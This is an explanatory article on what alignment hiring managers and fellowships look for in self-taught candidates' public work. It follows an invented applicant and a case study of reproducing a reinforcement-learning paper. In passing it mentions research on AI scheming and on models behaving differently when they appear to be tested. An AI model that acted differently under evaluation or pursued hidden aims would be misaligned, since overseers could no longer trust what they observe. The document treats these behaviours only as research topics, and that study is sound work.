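# What alignment hiring managers say they look for in self-taught candidates' public work

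## How alignment teams hire and where a candidate's public work is read

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and to find out when those systems do not. In an older hiring post, DeepMind said it wanted to avoid AI systems knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers study how a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) comes to misbehave, examine its internal computations, or build controls to limit the damage if a model is misaligned. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists duties of all these kinds.

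Some people learn alignment work mainly outside any degree or job in the subject, and publish blog posts and code in the hope that an employer will notice. Public work means anything a candidate has made that an employer can inspect without asking for it. How much it helps depends partly on its quality and partly on whether anyone in the hiring process opens it.

### Employers and roles

The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire for their own safety teams. Independent research organisations also hire, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, and Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. Government employers include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies before release.

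Most alignment teams advertise for research scientists and research engineers. In AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up, while engineers build the systems that let those experiments run quickly and at scale. AISI asks applicants which way they lean and hires across the whole range between the two. Google DeepMind and Anthropic separate the roles even less. DeepMind thinks of everyone on its safety team as a "member of technical staff" and expects even its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, engineers there do a lot of research and are often first authors of the company's papers. So a self-taught candidate gains little by presenting only ideas or only code, whichever role they apply for.

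### MATS and other fellowships

Many candidates apply for a fellowship before they apply for a job. Of the fellowships, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has published the most about how it selects people. It pairs people entering the field with experienced researchers, many of them employees of the organisations named above, for twelve weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a *stream*, sets its research agenda and chooses among its applicants. The streams are grouped into broad *tracks* such as Empirical or Policy & Governance. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow receives $1,600 a week, works on an independent project and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. About three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to a post for prospective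 applicants (MATS, 2026).

MATS is one of many research fellowships in the field. Constellation, a nonprofit, runs the Astra Fellowship, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such fellowships in 2026.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that training programmes can lead to jobs because organisations are short of senior people to guide juniors. They therefore look for recruits who need little guidance, and the best evidence of that comes from someone who has already worked with the candidate, which a fellowship provides. MATS has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the explanation is plausible, and part of it can be seen at Google DeepMind, where colleagues of the people who hire also mentor external researchers. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's safety team, wrote in 2025 that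 around ten of its members did substantial mentoring outside the company and had supervised about 50 external researchers over the previous year.

### What employers hope to find

Marek is an invented applicant whose case will illustrate the stages of hiring. He writes payroll software and has spent four months of evenings on an experiment to see whether small language models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. At first they seemed to, but then he noticed that his test-like prompts were also longer than the others. When he made the lengths equal, the difference vanished in two of his three models. He has published a blog post about this and a repository, a public folder of code with its history of changes.

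Employers and mentors come back most often to three qualities, and Marek's project could show each of them.

**Research taste** is the ability to choose promising questions, design informative experiments and know when to stop. AISI's definition includes avoiding dead ends; MATS's interviewees also stressed scoping a project and setting priorities without constant guidance. People in the field do not fully agree on what the term covers. In Marek's post, a concrete sign of it would be that he ran the cheap check on prompt length before paying to repeat the experiment on larger models.

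Hiring managers less often ask for **honest reporting of negative results** by name. A negative result is one that counts against the hoped-for conclusion, such as a null result, where an experiment doesn't find the effect it looked for. Apollo Research, in *Careers at Apollo*, asks for a "scientific mindset", meaning openness to alternative explanations and no overfitting to a preferred conclusion. The sign to look for is how early a write-up reports negative results. If Marek's opening paragraph reports the two models in which the effect disappeared as well as the one in which it survived, readers get evidence of this mindset that a list of skills could not give them.

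**Engineering skill** is the ability to write, debug and run the code that experiments need, including inside a large codebase that other people wrote. A repository shows some of this directly, for example if a stranger can install Marek's code, run one command and get the graph in the post. A solo project gives almost no evidence of whether a candidate can work in other people's code.

### One applicant, stage by stage

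Marek first fills in an application form, and the chance that anyone reads his public work at this stage varies a great deal between employers. AISI required a track record of "publicly visible contributions", which could include blog posts, for its 2026 role, so its reviewers had a reason to look. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of the résumé. Google DeepMind screens CVs together with a short note on why the applicant would fit, and promises that a real person will read the note. None of this guarantees that a reviewer will click a link. Shah remarked in 2025 that the first review already took so much time that he did not want two teams reading every application. It is safer to assume that a busy reviewer will read the line describing Marek's experiment and perhaps stop there. Even that line helps, since the rest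 of his CV is about payroll.

Other employers deliberately hide public work at this stage. In Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*, the research group's staff filter applicants on anonymised answers before they look at any CV. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 round, describes a different approach, in which a language model screened out applicants who clearly missed a minimum bar and the rest received model-graded scores before any applicants reached individual mentors. For the Empirical track, the score combined research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Research skills and technical execution correspond fairly well to taste and engineering. Honesty about results has no heading, though a grader might count it under research skills. A grader of any kind can weigh only what it receives, so Marek would do better to describe his finding in the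 form than to rely on the link.

The next stage is a timed work test, which lets teams compare applicants on similar work. Empirical applicants who advance at MATS take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding one. Apollo Research's take-home task lasts two to two and a half hours. Epoch AI pays applicants for a task of five to ten hours, and its graders don't know whose work they are marking. METR relies on work tests more than most, and says in *Member of Technical Staff Research* that it evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests".

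Nobody needs to open Marek's repository here, and nobody should if marking is anonymous. His project helps him only through what he learned by doing it. But his blog post shows which question he chose for himself and whether he kept working on it for four months, which a test of a few hours with a set question can't show.

At MATS, mentors review applications to their own streams after the central assessments. They often add interviews and work tests, then rank the applicants they want, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own. Mentors are probably the people most likely to read a blog post from start to finish, because they will supervise whoever they are matched with for twelve weeks. MATS tells applicants that blog posts and open-source projects can help show mentors that an applicant learns quickly and produces results.

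**Interviews.** Interviewers discuss a candidate's public work directly. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, by Yong and Joseph, describes several types of safety-specific question. An interviewer may pose an open problem and watch how the candidate breaks it up, ask which alignment problems are most neglected and then push back on the answer, or ask the candidate to present a project and say what they would do differently. Marek can prepare best for the last of these, provided the work is really his. He might be asked why he used three models or what else could explain the surviving effect, and he will struggle to answer if he copied the design decisions from someone else. It matters less whether the interviewer has read his post beforehand, because the conversation will cover most of what it contains.

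The remaining interviews test other things. Anthropic uses live coding tools. Google DeepMind runs a short screening interview, about four more on a range of topics, and then a round to match people with teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Google DeepMind allows coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. AISI and Apollo Research both end with a conversation with leadership. Apollo uses its final interview partly to judge whether the candidate shares the organisation's aims, since a repository gives almost no evidence of that.

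**References.** MATS collects the names of two referees on the first form, contacts them only for selected applicants, and sends them its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This is Marek's weakest stage, because his manager can vouch for his work on payroll software, while the people MATS interviewed gave the most weight to recommendations from colleagues they already trusted. Public work cannot replace such a recommendation, but it can lead to one, and MATS recommends publishing partly as a way to "cultivate strong references". If a researcher comments on Marek's post and then runs the follow-up with him, that researcher can be his referee.

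Some employers end the hiring process with a trial, in which they work alongside the candidate. According to METR's *Careers*, its trial usually takes about two days in person, and METR pays for it, subject to visa rules. By then the employer can watch Marek work and has little need for the blog. But several organisations that MATS interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Four months of unsupervised work can help an employer judge a candidate's independence, if the commit history (the dated record of changes to the code) shows that the work happened as described.

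### Four kinds of evidence, and why they can disagree

Marek's story shows where someone could read his work, but not whether reading it changes the decision. The available evidence is of different kinds, which are easy to confuse.

*Stated preference* is what employers and mentors say they value. For example, in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), leaders of AI safety organisations strongly urged candidates to publish. *Selection* is whom they actually choose, as in the ranked lists that MATS mentors produce. *Performance* is how the chosen people do afterwards, which MATS measures partly through mentors' ratings of their fellows. *Employment* is who ends up with a job in the field. MATS's analysis of its own selection, generated in May (MATS, 2026), draws on applications from five cohorts, mentor evaluations, publications and an alumni survey,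 so it bears on selection, performance and employment.

Public work that hiring managers sincerely value may still not get a candidate hired or predict how well they will do the job. A hiring manager may admire good blog posts but never see Marek's because an anonymous filter removed him first. A mentor may choose the applicant with the best post, then find that writing well about one's own experiment is a poor predictor of working well on someone else's. An excellent fellow may finish without a job offer because no team has a senior person free to supervise, or because a large company has frozen its headcount.

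A study of fellows alone can also understate how well public work predicts performance, even when selectors used it well. Suppose that applicants score 1, 2 or 3 on public work and, independently, 1, 2 or 3 on a work test, with all nine combinations equally common, and that later performance is the sum of the two scores. Across all applicants, average performance rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as the public-work score goes up. If only applicants with a total of at least 4 are admitted, those who scored 1 on public work must have scored 3 on the test, and the averages among those admitted are 4, 4.5 and 5. Each extra point on public work is now associated with half a point of performance instead of a full point, although its contribution to performance hasn't changed.

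Data on rejected applicants also matters for a simpler reason. If 80 per cent of the people a team hired had published a blog post, but so had 80 per cent of the people it rejected, then having a post didn't distinguish the two groups. Employers seldom release the figure for rejected applicants, and those applicants can't say why they were turned down, since neither Anthropic nor Apollo Research gives feedback on résumés. MATS holds application records for both groups, which allows a comparison. But even publishing all of these records wouldn't show how rejected applicants would have done, because mentors rate only the fellows they took. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* had no ratings for the summer 2026 cohort because the programme was still running.

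## What Anthropic and Apollo Research tell applicants to show

Since at least July 2025, Anthropic has told applicants to put public work at the top of their résumés, but its description of that work has changed slightly. That summer, its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, listed interesting independent research, an "insightful" blog post, or "substantial contributions" to open-source software. The 2026 version changes "insightful" to "thoughtful" and drops "substantial".

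Anthropic may have cut "substantial" only to save space, since it shortened the whole page. A candidate who once corrected a spelling mistake in a project's documentation now meets the wording, but a reviewer is unlikely to care. The 2025 adjectives and the heading above them, "We value direct evidence of ability", are probably still a better guide to what impresses reviewers.

More importantly, the 2026 page omits two statements that Anthropic made in 2025. The first was that it required neither a PhD nor previous experience of machine learning (ML). The second was a warning that some roles did expect ML experience, with advice to ask a recruiter if unsure. Someone who reads only the 2026 page will read that Anthropic cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it", and will have to find the exceptions in the job advertisements.

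In both versions of the page, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much say in the company's direction. In 2025 it explained that it had tailored its interviews to its candidates, who tended to have either a lot of engineering experience or very little, and likewise for research experience. Marek should therefore apply as an engineer, even though the top item on his résumé will be an experiment.

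### Staff figures and an applicant's chances

Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no prior ML experience and about half have PhDs. These figures cover only the people it hired, and an applicant's chances also depend on how many similar people it turned down.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 900 of them without ML experience, and that Anthropic hires five from each group. Half of the new staff then have no ML experience, as the careers page reports, but applicants with ML experience had a 5 per cent chance of being hired, compared with about 0.6 per cent for those without it. If 900 of the 1,000 had ML experience instead, the two chances would be swapped, and half of the new staff would still have no ML experience.

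Anthropic gives no breakdown of its applicants that would show which case is closer to the truth. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and four colleagues reported that the interpretability team had hired 10 people during 2023 and had reached 17 members by April 2024. They guessed that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time posts. They didn't say how many people had applied, so readers can't work out an applicant's odds of being hired.

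The two figures also don't show how many employees are like Marek, who has neither a PhD nor a previous job in ML. If half of the staff had no previous ML experience and half hold PhDs, the share with neither could be anywhere from zero to a half. It would be zero if everyone who was new to ML had a doctorate, perhaps in physics. Anthropic adds that plenty of its employees never went to college, so a degree isn't necessary, but those employees may have already had ML experience.

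Someone with "no prior ML experience" may still be an experienced engineer, such as a programmer who has spent ten years keeping large distributed systems running. "Technical staff" also covers the whole company, so the proportions on its alignment teams could be quite different.

### What the advertisements add

Anthropic's interpretability team tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned by studying its internal numbers. In the January 2026 version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the team asked for engineers with five to ten or more years of experience building software and some experience contributing to empirical AI research. By April, the team had revised the text. It still asked for the same software experience, but it asked for curiosity about the field instead of research experience and added that "no research experience is required!"

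According to the April advertisement, the team also wants experienced engineers because engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck as the research has grown, and because it now applies its methods in safety audits of frontier models, with real deadlines. One sample project is a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs. A repository built around three small models can't show that its owner could build such a pipeline. So the role became more open to people who have never done research, but not to people who have written little software. Marek's years in payroll may count for more here than his experiment does, although payroll systems are very different from a pipeline of this kind.

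The balance is different for scientists. In its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* listing, as it stood in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a strong track record of scientific research in any field and "some work on Interpretability". It also looks for people who like writing up their results, including null ones. A self-taught candidate could plausibly meet the interpretability requirement with one careful project, such as a replication of a published result. The track record is much harder to build alone, and a single blog post would hardly count as one.

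Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to understand and steer the behaviour of powerful AI systems, wants people who can run "elegant and thorough machine learning experiments" (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*). As of May 2026, a job-board listing for the team's London office, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, requires significant experience in software, ML or research engineering, and some experience of contributing to empirical AI research projects. It is unclear whether a project done alone counts as "contributing", but the wording doesn't rule it out.

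In the scientist and Alignment Science advertisements, Anthropic asks for a deep background in some field and a modest amount of relevant AI work. Public work can most easily meet the second requirement. The careers page mentions only that requirement, which is likely to mislead readers. Nothing in these advertisements suggests that a good blog post can replace five years of professional software experience or a research record.

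These requirements are not quite as strict as they look. Anthropic tells applicants that not every strong candidate will meet every listed qualification, and it accepts an equivalent combination of education, training and experience in place of a bachelor's degree. The April advertisement also ties the required years of experience to the level of the post. Anthropic publishes no examples of exceptions, so it is unclear how flexible it is in practice.

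Applying to Anthropic to resolve this uncertainty can delay a candidate's next attempt. The company invites rejected candidates to re-apply after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills change materially. If Marek applied a month before finishing his project and Anthropic rejected him, he would have to hope that the finished version counted as a material change.

The application form for the April engineering role has no separate field for public work. Applicants must supply a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, and can add a cover letter "or anything else you want to share". They also explain why they want to work at Anthropic. The company says it values this answer highly and that great answers are often 200–400 words long. Marek could use part of his answer to explain why he cares whether models behave differently when they are being tested.

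### The interpretability team's guide

In the scientist advertisement, Anthropic refers applicants to a guide, "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", for the skills it looks for. Sam Zimmerman, who wrote the guide for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), groups readers by background and tells each group what it probably lacks.

In his account, engineers usually need to spend time on machine learning fundamentals and get used to the particular difficulties of basic science. Academic researchers usually have too little experience with large, complicated codebases and fast-paced team research. He advises them to write clean code that runs reasonably fast, learn the range of what Python can do, and get comfortable working in a shared codebase.

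To get there, Zimmerman suggests contributing to mature open-source projects by fixing bugs, adding tests or submitting new features. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue" so that newcomers can find them. On the careers page, an open-source contribution is evidence for a recruiter, while Zimmerman recommends it because more experienced developers will comment on the code, which seldom happens when a self-taught candidate works alone. A record of such contributions also shows that Marek can change code other people wrote and satisfy its maintainers, which his own repository cannot show.

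Zimmerman's guide offers no path for someone with neither engineering nor research experience, which fits the advertisements better than the careers page. He addresses his engineering reader as a "senior engineer" and assumes that his research reader has a background in basic research. Marek belongs to the first group, and the advice for engineers describes him fairly well. His code probably works, but it is unclear whether he can do science.

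### The Fellows Program

Anthropic follows the approach of its careers page most closely in its Fellows Program, which funds and mentors people for four months of AI safety research. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, it invited promising technical people to apply "regardless of previous experience". Its firm requirements were fluency in Python, four months of full-time availability, and permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because it couldn't sponsor visas for fellows.

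It also looked for people with a strong technical background in a field such as computer science, mathematics, physics or cybersecurity, who can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. The programme, which asks the least about experience, lists empirical ML research experience and open-source contributions only among things that strong candidates "may also have", so public work is optional.

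That makes sense because Anthropic can measure fellowship applicants' ability itself through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. But it checks references alongside the initial application, so Marek's lack of a referee who knows his research could hurt him sooner here than at MATS.

A good solo project resembles what fellows do. They work mainly with open-source models and with commercial models that anyone can pay to use over the internet. Marek could use most of the same tools, but he couldn't match the roughly $15,000 a month that each fellow gets for computing. Fellows aim for a public result such as a paper submission, and Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced a paper. One group of fellows and mentors showed that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. A fellow is likely to leave with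 much stronger public work than most people could produce alone. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to more than 40 per cent of earlier fellows.

### Hobbhahn's advice from both sides

Marius Hobbhahn, now Apollo Research's chief executive, applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022. He was doing a PhD in machine learning, had read widely about AI safety and expected to find a position easily. He reached the final stages of several hiring processes but received no offers. A year later he was running Apollo's hiring. His *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), written in a personal capacity, describes what he learned as an applicant and an employer.

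His main advice to applicants is to get good at the work they want to be hired for and publish evidence of it. Someone who wants a job in interpretability should do an interpretability project and put the code on GitHub. He considers this a better use of time than networking or preparing for interviews with the short programming puzzles on LeetCode.

He argues for it by comparing two hypothetical applicants for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in ML, believe in the organisation's mission and have good ideas for projects, but Candidate B has also spent three months on an interpretability project with public code and a written report. An employer can judge B's skills far more accurately. B's decision to apply afterwards suggests that B enjoyed the work, and finishing the project is some evidence of stamina. B also needs less time before contributing. Hobbhahn thinks the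 three months make a huge difference to the employer, even though they add little to the roughly five years of education both candidates have.

The comparison is persuasive only if B's project is good. More accurate judgement helps only people who are better than the employer would otherwise have guessed. Suppose an employer interviews anyone it thinks has at least a 30 per cent chance of being good enough, and would give someone with Marek's CV 10 per cent. A strong project might raise that estimate to 40 per cent, and a weak one might lower it to 5. Marek gains an interview if his project is strong and loses nothing if it is weak, since he wasn't going to get one anyway. An applicant whose CV alone earned an estimate of 35 per cent could lose an interview by publishing something careless. This gives outsiders in particular a reason to publish, and people with strong credentials a reason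 to be choosier about what they link to.

Before Hobbhahn had applied for anything, several people and organisations asked him to apply for a position or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned one of his blog posts as the reason. He was already an experienced researcher by then, so a first post by an unknown writer will probably attract less attention. He says working alone is much harder than working with a mentor or collaborators, so he strongly recommends programmes such as MATS.

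In his own job search, he considered five or six organisations and estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance of an offer from each, and about an even chance of at least one offer. Six applications at 11 per cent each would give that total if the outcomes were independent. They probably weren't, because every employer saw the same strengths and gaps. That made it more likely that all of them would reject him, as they did.

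### How well interviews and CVs measure ability

Hobbhahn came to believe that hiring in AI safety is mostly meritocratic. He had conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews in 2023 by the time he wrote, and was surprised by how much he could learn in such a short time. He argues that an interviewer can quickly find the limits of someone's expertise with a well-chosen question, and that it is very hard to pass for a good ML engineer for an hour without being one. He also cites his own experience as an applicant. Whenever he felt he had done badly in an interview, he was rejected, and whenever he learned who had got the job, that person seemed clearly the better fit.

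This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Hobbhahn judged his rivals after he knew the result, when it is easy to find reasons why the winner deserved to win. His experience supports the claim that interviews expose bluffing, but it can't show whether interviews also miss good people, since he, like MATS's mentors, could follow only the people he took on.

Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS, agreed with most of the post but objected to Hobbhahn's advice for applicants rejected without an interview. Hobbhahn had told them "You clearly aren't there yet", and that they should probably build their skills for another six months or so. Nanda had screened a lot of CVs and found the process very noisy. He wrote that screeners can easily give too much weight to credentials and achievements that are simple to recognise, that some applicants bury the important facts, and that six months of study may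 not show up clearly on paper. He learned far more about his own MATS applicants from a ten-hour work task, and he accepted many who looked mediocre on paper.

Hobbhahn changed the line to "You might not be there yet" and credited Nanda with the point. This small correction matters for public work because most employers first see that work on a CV. If screeners favour what they easily recognise, a finished project with a clear one-line description has an advantage partly for that reason, whatever its quality. An equally able applicant who had no free evenings for a project then looks worse than they are. Nanda suggested that people who keep failing at this stage ask a friend, ideally one who has hired in the field, to review their CV. That may help Marek sooner than another six months of study, since his problem could be that payroll fills the first page.

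### Apollo's advertisements since the post

Apollo has built much of Hobbhahn's advice into its own hiring. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) requires no formal background or industry experience and welcomes self-taught candidates. It does require experience of empirical research related to scheming, AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) or evaluations (tests of what a model can or tends to do). That experience may come from academia, industry or independent research. Apollo is more explicit than Anthropic that independent work can count towards a requirement.

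Apollo also wants a track record of excellent scientific writing, strong software engineering, and broad experience getting language models to do what one wants, through methods ranging from careful prompting to further training. A blog post is direct evidence of writing skill. Apollo invites applicants to share links to relevant work samples but doesn't require them. Its approach falls between that of METR, which relies primarily on work tests, and that of AISI, which required publicly visible contributions.

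The three technical interviews are closely related to the job, and Apollo promises no LeetCode-style general coding puzzles. It suggests preparing with hands-on evaluation projects, such as testing an AI agent with Inspect, the software framework it uses for its own evaluations. An applicant who spends a few weeks on such a project and publishes it will also have a work sample.

Apollo uses AI tools to help screen résumés, but it says a human looks at every one. Nanda's point about noise and his remedy apply here too.

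A more recent advertisement, Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, was still on a job board in August 2026. Apollo still welcomes self-taught candidates and uses the same interview stages, but it now lists a range of strengths and expects a successful applicant to excel in one or several. A person working at home can develop some of these, such as turning a vague concept into a concrete experiment or constantly tinkering with new AI workflows. Experience of training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is harder to get without money for hardware. Apollo wants people who have worked through GPU failures and unstable training runs.

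Apollo also looks for researchers who always try to shorten the time between experiments. Marek's four months may look slow to a reader who doesn't know he worked only in the evenings, so he should state how many hours he spent and how many versions of the experiment he ran.

His topic suits Apollo well, because Apollo wants to study how models come to recognise evaluations and how to test models that do. Candidate B in Hobbhahn's 2023 example would be a worse match for Apollo today, because Apollo states in both advertisements that it isn't hiring for interpretability. The advice to "do the work you want to be hired for" is therefore harder to follow than it sounds. Hobbhahn noted that organisations' publications usually lag three to six months behind their current work, so a candidate who spends several months on a project modelled on an employer's latest paper may be most of a year behind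 when they apply. Working on a question that several employers care about is safer.

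## Two stated bars for engineering skill: a pull request and a replicated paper

Most employers ask for "strong" engineering without saying how strong. Andy Jones of Anthropic has named a task that a good enough engineer should be able to do, and Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, has named a blog post that impressed him when he was choosing interns.

### Jones's test

In November 2021, during Anthropic's first year, the engineer Jones (2021) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that AI safety labs wanted to interview anyone who could write "a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library".

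A library is code that many programs share. Jones's example is PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks. Anyone can change their own copy of PyTorch's code, then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to add the change to the official version. Automated tests run on the new code, the maintainers comment on it, the contributor revises it, and the maintainers accept or refuse it. Jones meant a substantial pull request to be one that added a new feature or fixed a serious bug and took a few weeks' work.

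Suppose Marek finds that a library's function for averaging a model's errors gives the wrong result when some entries are blanks that it should skip. He writes ten lines of code that reproduce the fault, then reads several files written by strangers until he finds the line that counts the blanks. His fix is short, but it makes two of the library's existing tests fail because another function relied on the wrong count, so he repairs that function too. He adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A maintainer objects that users' programs will give different results and asks him to make the new behaviour optional for now. Marek thinks this is overcautious, but he does it.

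An employer can see on the pull request's public page that Marek found his way around unfamiliar code, changed it without breaking it and accepted criticism, and that an expert with no stake in his career approved the result. The employer learns much less about his research taste, since his work was limited to fixing a bug.

Jones liked the test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. Safety researchers had recently begun to experiment on large language models such as GPT-3, and their projects had hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. He went further in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, writing that all of Anthropic's research came down to this kind of work.

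Jones's post asked whether a reader could write a pull request, "hypothetically!", as a test for engineers to give themselves. It did not promise an interview for a merged one. The test also asked for the person's thoughts on AI and the future. When a commenter objected that this would reward fluent speakers in an interview, Jones replied that it was only for self-assessment. A real pull request is still the most convincing way for candidates to show that they can write one.

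On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, one reader asked Jones for something more precise than "great" engineers. Jones answered that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define the quality, but had focused on details and missed the overall quality, so he preferred a test that captured skills nobody could list. Another reader pointed out that a candidate must first think of a worthwhile change, which takes a thorough knowledge of the library and its shortcomings. Marek would face this difficulty. The "good first issue" labels that Anthropic's interpretability guide recommends would give him a place to start, but most tasks with that label are smaller than what Jones had in mind.

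Jones was less demanding about machine learning. He thought someone comfortable with multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough in a few months of full-time work that it would no longer be their main obstacle to an ML engineering job. Experience with numerical software and distributed systems, which spread one job over many machines, was harder to find. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety.

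The test is no longer current. In its 2026 job advertisements, Anthropic asks engineers for substantial experience and names no comparable task, though its interpretability team still puts engineering ahead of a research background, as Jones did. Jones's post lists Apollo Research, which didn't exist in 2021, as a place to apply, so someone revised the post after that year but left the test unchanged. That is weak evidence that people in the field still found the test useful a couple of years later. Since then, some teams at frontier AI companies have begun to let AI agents write whole features, according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, so a merged change is less certain to be its author's own work.

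### Shah's example

On the Effective Altruism Forum, an aspiring research engineer asked what made a self-taught applicant worth interviewing. Shah, by then at DeepMind, replied that he knew of no easily described bar, and offered an anecdote. When he was looking at applicants for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, a post by Matthew Rahtz was easily enough for an interview and made most of the case for hiring him.

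Shah's standard was for interns at an academic centre, though it could easily be mistaken for DeepMind's hiring standard. He was a PhD student until 2020, according to CHAI's profile *Rohin Shah*, and was helping to choose the centre's interns. An internship is a smaller commitment for an employer than a permanent job. Shah added that the post would have been enough for an interview at DeepMind, but he didn't say whether it would have brought Rahtz close to an offer there.

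Elsewhere in the thread, Shah said DeepMind would be happy to hire self-taught people as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists. He conceded that it had too many applicants to interview them all, so it might be rejecting some self-taught engineers before they could show what they knew. DeepMind would, however, interview anyone he recommended. A post as good as Rahtz's would therefore have helped an applicant most if it reached someone like Shah, who would read it and could recommend its author.

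Rahtz's next piece of research suggests that CHAI did take him on. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, June 2019) presents a way for a person to teach a simulated spacecraft to land by building up simple manoeuvres. Rahtz was the first author, his three co-authors were at Berkeley, CHAI supported the work, and the acknowledgements thank Shah for his comments. Rahtz gave a Zürich address, and the paper doesn't mention an internship, so the connection is likely but not certain. The new system used the method of learning from human preferences that Rahtz had reproduced in his post. In the group's tests, that method alone produced a successful landing policy in only one of three runs, while the new system succeeded in all three.

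CHAI also used his code. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates CHAI's copy of the repository to November 2019. Rahtz and Wild write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that Cody Wild did most of the restructuring in spring 2020 so that other researchers could plug the code into their projects. CHAI's use of the code is an unusually strong endorsement of a repository that began as a side project, although it needed significant changes first.

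### What Rahtz reproduced

In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes the rule that rewards the program being trained (the agent). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an agent could instead learn from a person who repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips of its behaviour. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict the person's choices, and the agent trained on the rewards this network predicted.

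Rahtz set out to reproduce this result to improve his skills, and published his account on his blog, *Amid Fish*, on 6 April 2018. The README (the introductory file) of his repository, *learning from human preferences*, lists three milestones: his agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square, to play the video game Pong, and to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. A human made the choices only in Enduro; in the other two, the program generated them from the game's ordinary rewards.

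It was a partial reproduction, and in the README Rahtz lists the features of the original that he left out, with reasons. For example, the original researchers allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person picks a clip at random. Rahtz writes that he omitted this because he couldn't see how to include it in a way that would affect the training.

Rahtz (2018) planned to spend about three months of spare time on the project he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He thought that estimate was pessimistic, but the work took around eight months. Other commitments caused much of the delay, and the rest was mainly debugging. Getting even a supposedly simple environment to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. He spent about $850 renting computers, including 442 hours on graphics processors, and also used his university's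 cluster for free. Many self-taught candidates would not have that much money to spend or access to a cluster.

Random variation between runs added to the cost. Near the end, Rahtz reran the settings that had worked for the moving dot three times, changing only the random numbers, and only one run succeeded. Such instability was common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* describes how randomness in the test environments and in the methods themselves makes published results hard to interpret, and its abstract calls for stricter reporting. If a program works a third of the time, three runs will all fail about 30 per cent of the time (two thirds cubed), and a beginner could throw away working code. Rahtz estimated that testing one idea properly on Pong, with three runs, cost about $15.

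### How Rahtz found the normalisation bug

One bug delayed Rahtz for a couple of months. He had finished the basic program, but the agent didn't learn. The reward predictor was the obvious place to look, but it seemed to be working, because it accurately predicted the choices between clips.

The README helps to explain how it could be accurate and still be part of the problem. The predictor gives each clip a score and turns the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first clip:

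P(first clip preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The probability is about 73 per cent whether the scores r₁ and r₂ are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, because it depends only on the difference between them. So all the predictor's scores can drift upwards without affecting its accuracy. But the agent receives the scores themselves as rewards, and it has little to learn from if it gets 102 for good behaviour and 101 for bad. Normalising the scores (subtracting their average and dividing by their spread) turns 102 and 101 into 1 and −1.

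Rahtz found the fault almost by accident. While working on a very simple environment, he gave the network the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and the results got much better. He didn't understand why the change made such a large difference in such a simple setting, so he decided to find out before going any further.

He realised that subtracting one frame from the next removed the unchanging background and left only the moving dot. Normalising the pixels would have dealt with the background too, which suggested that something was wrong with his normalisation. The program used the video frames to train both the agent and the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to normalise them for the reward predictor. There was also a bug in how he normalised the rewards, which he noticed only when he looked closely at the predicted values.

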